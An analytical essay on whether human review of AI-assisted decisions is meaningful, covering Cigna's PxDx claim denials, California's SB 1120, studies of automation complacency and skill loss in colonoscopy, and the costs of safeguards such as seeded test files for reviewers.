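In American health insurance, a doctor's signature can involve very little review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system compared the treatment on each claim with a list of treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When the treatment was not on the list, a company doctor could sign the denial as part of a batch without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

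Cigna replied that the reporting misrepresented PxDx, which it called a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures. Whether PxDx used AI does not affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim. Cigna also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That is a fair point, but patients could still be billed for claims Cigna rejected.

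In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued in California. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the patients argued that signing a program's output in bulk did not meet that requirement. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue. At this stage the judge had to take the patients' account as true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

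California had meanwhile passed SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may now deny a treatment as medically unnecessary. This person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and also applies to reviews after treatment, so Cigna's two main replies would not exempt a similar system. Like other state insurance law, it generally does not cover health plans that employers fund themselves.

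SB 1120 sets no minimum time for review. Nobody can consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds, so the Cigna figures would be an easy case. A harder case would be a doctor who spends 90 seconds reading an AI-written summary, finds it convincing and signs the denial. She has the licence and the authority, and the summary mentions each item the law requires her to consider. But if the software left out a failed earlier treatment, she may have approved the summary's version of the history without assessing the history herself.

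### What records can prove

These rules differ in form but largely require the same things of a reviewer: competence, access to the relevant information and the power to change the outcome. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, whose duties start on 1 January 2027, define human involvement similarly. None of the rules specifies how long a review must take, but a reviewer needs enough time to meet the other requirements.

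| Requirement | What records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Licence, training, results on test cases | Whether she used her skill on this file |
| Information | Which documents she opened before deciding | Whether she read them, and what the system failed to find |
| Time | Minutes between opening the file and signing | What she did in those minutes |
| Power to change the outcome | Written authority, past overrides, how managers responded | Whether she felt free to override this time |

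Records can prove that a review was inadequate much more easily than they can prove it was meaningful. A log showing 1.2 seconds per claim rules out individual review, but one showing ten minutes per claim could mean that the reviewer read the claim carefully or was away from the desk.

A regulator can't interpret a reviewer's override record without knowing how often the system is wrong. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office handles 40 applications in a week and overrides none. The system is wrong in 23.5% of the cases that reach reviewers, so if errors are spread evenly, the chance that all 40 recommendations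 were right is less than one in 40,000, and she has almost certainly missed an error. If the system were right 99% of the time, that chance would be about two in three, and the same record would be unremarkable. The regulator should therefore ask for the system's independently measured error rate as well as the number of overrides.

The same blog post said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. An office can support this with evidence, for example by showing that staff who frequently override the system receive the same appraisals and promotions as their colleagues. It would be harder to defend a rule that requires a supervisor's approval for overriding the system but not for accepting its output.

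### Does the duty to review protect anyone?

Ben Green argues that rules like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the human reviewer, and that they shift blame from the agency and its vendor to a caseworker with little control.

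Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in a particular decision at all, and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under Article 14, by contrast, a system could meet the requirement to allow an override even if no one had tested whether its users override the right cases.

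The radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study and the law students in Los Angeles both corrected some of their software's mistakes, so the claim that people can't oversee these systems is too strong as a general rule. But these results came from particular tasks and screens, so an agency can't assume that its own reviewers would do as well. That supports Green's demand for evidence in advance.

One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including protecting people's dignity, justifying decisions and making someone accountable for them. The GDPR's safeguards reflect some of these purposes, since they let an applicant put their side to a person and contest the result. The man with the severance pay could explain his payslip to an official with the power to pay him, which would help him even if that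 official were poor at spotting the system's errors unaided.

This is a good reason to keep human appeals, but it doesn't justify a quick signature on every initial decision. The family facing eviction gains nothing from a reviewer who never hears from them. Appeals also help only the people who make them. According to Rucker and colleagues, Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the doctor's click would be the only human review of the other 285,000.

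## Keeping reviewers attentive, skilled and independent

An office can meet every legal requirement on the day it introduces an AI system and still have much weaker review a year later. People notice fewer errors when errors are rare, they have less reason to check a system that is usually right, and they may lose skills they no longer use. An office that tests its reviewers only at the start would miss this decline.

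### When errors become rare

Psychologists study rare targets with simple search tasks, such as finding a letter T among many Ls. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. North American screening programmes find only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the study *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, radiologists found some cancers when 50% of cases showed the disease but missed the same cancers when only 1% did. The settings also differed, because the 1% cases came up in what looked like normal work and the 50% cases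 in an obvious test. That difference is unlikely to explain the misses, since radiologists should, if anything, try harder with patients who seem real.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible causes of the effect. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, require more evidence before they call something a target, or look less often at the features that identify one.

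The miss rates may not carry over to benefits claims, because reading a claim differs from looking for a letter on a screen. If they did, and the AI system were wrong on 10% of the 400 applications that reach reviewers, the reviewers would miss about six of the 40 errors. If it were wrong on 1%, they would miss about one of four. Applicants would be better off with the more accurate system, although reviewers would miss a larger share of its errors. But the reviewers would work the same hours to prevent only about three errors a week instead of 34.

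The office's system is currently wrong on 23.5% of these files, but particular kinds of error are rare. A reviewer may see a misread severance payment only once in several months, and by then she may have stopped looking for one.

### A queue without easy cases

Routing should make errors easier to catch, because the AI system closes the cases it is most likely to have right. In the benefits office, this more than doubles the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong.

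The change would be much smaller in breast screening. In the American simulation of ruling out low-risk mammograms, the more cautious cut-off would have raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.8% to 1.1%. Cancers would still be very rare, so the laboratory results give little reason to expect radiologists to find 30% of the cancers they now miss, as the simulation assumed they would.

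Removing easy files also has drawbacks that an error rate doesn't measure. Those files gave reviewers a break between difficult ones and taught new staff what an ordinary payslip looks like, which helps them recognise a strange one. There seems to be little direct evidence on how caseworkers cope without easy files, but Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies, since a person who does only the hard parts of a job has less practice when doing them. The office could have reviewers take turns doing the weekly audit of closed cases, which would give them some easy files again without adding work.

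### Less effort as the AI system improves

A reviewer may also check less because checking no longer seems worth the effort. Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile only when the recommendation's chance of being wrong exceeds *C*, where *C* is the effort of checking a case as a fraction of the value of a correct decision.

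Suppose *C* is 0.1. A reviewer whose AI system is right 88% of the time will check everything, and all her decisions will be right. If an update raises the system's accuracy to 92%, she will stop checking, and the share of her decisions that are right will fall to 92%.

In this model, the reviewer acts sensibly because she gains more from the time she saves than she loses from the extra errors. But the model assumes that her checking is perfect. If it were only fairly accurate, a sufficiently good AI system would do better without her.

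To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real test result. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

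Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application, were less likely to follow its recommendations automatically, and were more accurate than recruiters with the 85% system. These differences came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did worse than inexperienced ones when using the 85% system.

The difference in accuracy was small, however. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated these figures from the paper's regression results:

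| AI support | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Collins describes the recruiters' results as about the same in all three groups. The weaker AI's advantage was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that also counted how confident recruiters were. He also points out that the instructions described the two systems differently, with phrases such as "performing very well" and "performing well", so nobody can tell whether recruiters reacted to the accuracy or to the wording.

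The figures also don't fit the image of people asleep at the wheel very well. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overridden at least one recommendation in ten, and they were usually wrong when they did. They seem to have put in less effort without handing over the decision. Collins concludes that firms should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is a better response than buying a worse AI, which would give up ten points of accuracy to gain one. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* stresses that Dell'Acqua does not recommend deploying worse models either, and suggests screens that get people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation.

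### Skill loss and the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others.

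The researchers measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

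The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which affects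 how much they find.

Another of the study's results suggests that the patients may have changed. After the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Trials usually find that such software increases detection, so either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

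Two later studies found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors' use of AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
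| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with either a fall, to as low as about 23%, or a rise, to as high as about 31%. That rules out a fall as steep as the main Polish estimate, but a smaller one is possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors used AI on some days but not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely, so the Polish effect might disappear once doctors no longer have AI. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, casts doubt on this explanation. Its doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, and their detection rate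 without it did not fall. However, the study was not randomised, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team says studies of this kind differ too much to allow definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Doctors who are used to having AI may well become less careful without it, but nobody has shown that they lose the ability to find adenomas.

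Caseworkers might be more vulnerable than these doctors. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Caseworkers rely mostly on skills like these. In interviews for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), people who worked with AI described losing practice in planning and checking quality, although interviews cannot show how much worse their work had become.

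### Why one session is too short

Most experiments on reliance last an hour or less, so they measure how people respond to an AI system that is new to them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance. Only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes as they use the system.

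The paper defines four effects by comparing people with different histories. Suppose a group of the office's reviewers would be this accurate today:

| History | Today | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | Work without it | 80% |
| Never had AI | Get it for the first time | 88% |
| Six months with AI | Still have it | 83% |
| Six months with AI | Lose it | 76% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 88 − 80 = 8 points. A one-hour experiment would find only this effect. The habituation effect is the change after six months of use among people who still have the AI, here 83 − 88 = −5 points. Adding the two gives the global effect, the office's net gain of 3 points. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, here 76 − 80 = −4 points.

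Habituation can also improve accuracy. Wang and Baiocchi consider people who gradually learn when to trust the system, as well as people who increasingly defer to it or tire of its alerts.

To measure all four effects, they propose a trial in which some reviewers always have AI, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. Switching the AI on and off at random from file to file is simpler but gives biased results, because reviewers carry habits formed with AI into the files they review without it. An office can use file-by-file switching to compare review times in the short run, but it needs separate groups of reviewers to learn the effects of a year with the system. The Polish study had no separate group without AI, since all four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other.

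### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The simplest protection is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI system's. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first with the option of AI help and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People's later performance depended less on how often they had asked for help than on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves. The paper suggests prompting people to make a first attempt but does not test this.

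The AI can still influence reviewers who make a first decision on their own, however. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI's reasoning swayed people who had already recorded their own answers. In the randomised trial of a customised chatbot, clinicians gained less from its opinion if they saw it after working on a case than if they saw it first. The clearest benefit of recording a first decision is that the office can measure how often the AI system changes a reviewer's mind, and whether it does so for the better.

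Reviewers can instead do the whole task themselves and then use AI as a final check. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested this with eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They worked alone, with AI from the start, or with AI as a final check. All the AI arrangements improved on unaided work. The final check gave more accurate counts of awakenings than AI from the start, but it took longer, and most participants preferred AI from the start. The comparison is rough because only eight people took part. The researchers also judged accuracy by the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours reviewers who follow the AI.

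The live part of the GEMINI study and the German software's "safety net" alerts are larger examples, both from breast screening. Both added little work because people looked again only when the software disagreed with them. But a benefits office that used AI only this way would give up the time it saves by having AI find the relevant pages first.

Reviewers may also work less carefully if they know a check will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support.

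### Making people slow down

Designers can also try to prevent reviewers from accepting a recommendation too quickly, an approach called cognitive forcing. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office should expect its staff to complain about the most effective measures.

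Extra time does little by itself if people don't know what to look for. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them wait before answering, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* required far more effort than a short wait. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

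Accuracy was about the same for people who had the list (73%), people who did not (74%) and GPT-4 alone (75%). Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many who found nothing that contradicted the answer took this as confirmation. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would have helped a layperson discover GPT-4's mistakes.

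A caseworker knows benefits law far better than these freelancers knew surgery, and she usually has the evidence in front of her. But she could make the same mistake with an incomplete file. If the employer's letter is missing, she can search every page for a reason to doubt the refusal, find none and become more certain that the refusal is right.

### Arguments for both sides

Showing reviewers the best case for each outcome might prevent this, because they would know what evidence against the recommendation looks like. In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those who also saw an argument for each possible answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so at best the arguments helped people do nearly as well as if they had always accepted its answer.

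The test used an old model and factual questions, where one of the two arguments had to be wrong. Opposing arguments may be more useful when the file supports either outcome, as it might when a reviewer must decide whether two flatmates live as a couple. The analysts who followed a coin flip when choosing a method had usually heard only one side. An office could try presenting opposing arguments on files that support either outcome first, and run the reversal test to check whether this reduces the recommendation's influence.

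### Practice without AI

If skills fade from disuse, restoring the practice that AI replaced could help. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues for this in medical training but does not test how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also did about half of their work without AI and showed no decline.

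The office could withhold all AI output on one file in ten, including some easy ones, and have a second person independently decide a sample of those files. Reviewers would get regular practice, and the office could find out whether their unaided accuracy was falling, which it could not do if every decision in its records came from a reviewer who had AI help.

### Seeded cases

The office can measure attention directly by planting files with known errors in the queue. Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and immediately afterwards displays a message that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

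Planted targets can also help people notice real ones. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some students also saw 50 planted displays, spread through the task, that always contained a T, and learned afterwards where it was. These students found more of the real Ts and raised almost no extra false alarms. Another group saw the planted displays in a single block and did about as well. Both groups took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

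When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever appeared more often in the planted displays. Another experiment suggested that the planted displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement. Reviewers who see many planted errors involving severance pay may therefore get better at noticing severance pay but not a missing letter. The office should plant many kinds of error and add new ones whenever an audit or appeal reveals them.

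Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

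Results from seeded cases are also easy to misread when they are used to judge individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from roughly 61% to 92%, so she could be missing anything from one error in 12 to two in five.

A manager who ranked staff on such results would often punish reviewers for bad luck. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 6% chance of catching 20 or fewer of 30. A team of ten equally good reviewers has a 47% chance that at least one will score that low.

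The office would need about 246 planted errors to estimate one reviewer's rate to within five percentage points. At two a week, or one for every 20 real files, that would take her more than two years. Ten reviewers would get through the same number in about three months, so the office can measure how well the group is doing much sooner than it can identify a weak reviewer. The planted files should differ from one another, because showing all ten reviewers the same easy error would reveal little about how well they catch other errors.

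The office also needs planted files in which the recommendation is right, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score. It has to remove every planted file before the payment system acts on it.

### What the protections cost

All these measures take some of the time that the office introduced AI to save. With an assistant like the one in Los Angeles, the office would spend about 4,450 minutes a week on its 400 reviews, saving about 54% of its original review time. The table shows how much of that saving would remain if the office added each measure separately. The estimates use assumed times of 15 minutes for an unaided review, one more minute to compare it with the recommendation, and three minutes to read arguments for both sides.

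| Measure | Extra minutes a week | Saving left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide first on all 400 files | 1,950 | 34% |
| Reviewers decide first on 40 files | 195 | 52% |
| A 30-second wait on every file | 200 | 52% |
| Arguments for both sides on 160 open cases | 480 | 49% |
| No AI output on 40 files | 155 | 52% |
| 20 seeded files | 220 | 51% |

The figure for seeded files excludes the work of writing them. Adding one seeded file for every five real ones, as Becker and colleagues did, would take about 890 minutes a week and leave a saving of 45%.

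Having reviewers decide first on every file is the most time-consuming measure, but it could still be worthwhile. If a wrong decision is as bad as wasting 1,000 minutes, the measure justifies the time it takes once it prevents two more errors a week than it causes. That is a modest target when 94 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, although the evidence does not show that deciding first would achieve it.

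The measure is harder to justify if the AI system improves until only four of the 400 are wrong. At the miss rate for very rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would catch about three of the four without it. The measure would then take 1,950 minutes a week to prevent at most one more error. It would make sense only for files like that of the family facing eviction, where an error does far more than 1,000 minutes' worth of harm.

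Counting prevented errors in this way leaves out the value of reviewers who can work without the system. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that AI support can suddenly become unavailable, for example after a cyberattack. The system could also become unusable if the income limit changed and it kept applying the old one. In either case, the office would need reviewers who could decide a claim from the file alone.

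A reasonable compromise would be to have reviewers decide a random tenth of the files before seeing the recommendation, which also gives them practice, and to add 20 seeded files a week. Together these would take about 420 minutes and leave a saving of 49%. The office should choose the tenth itself and show the recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded her decision, so that she cannot save her effort for the files that count.
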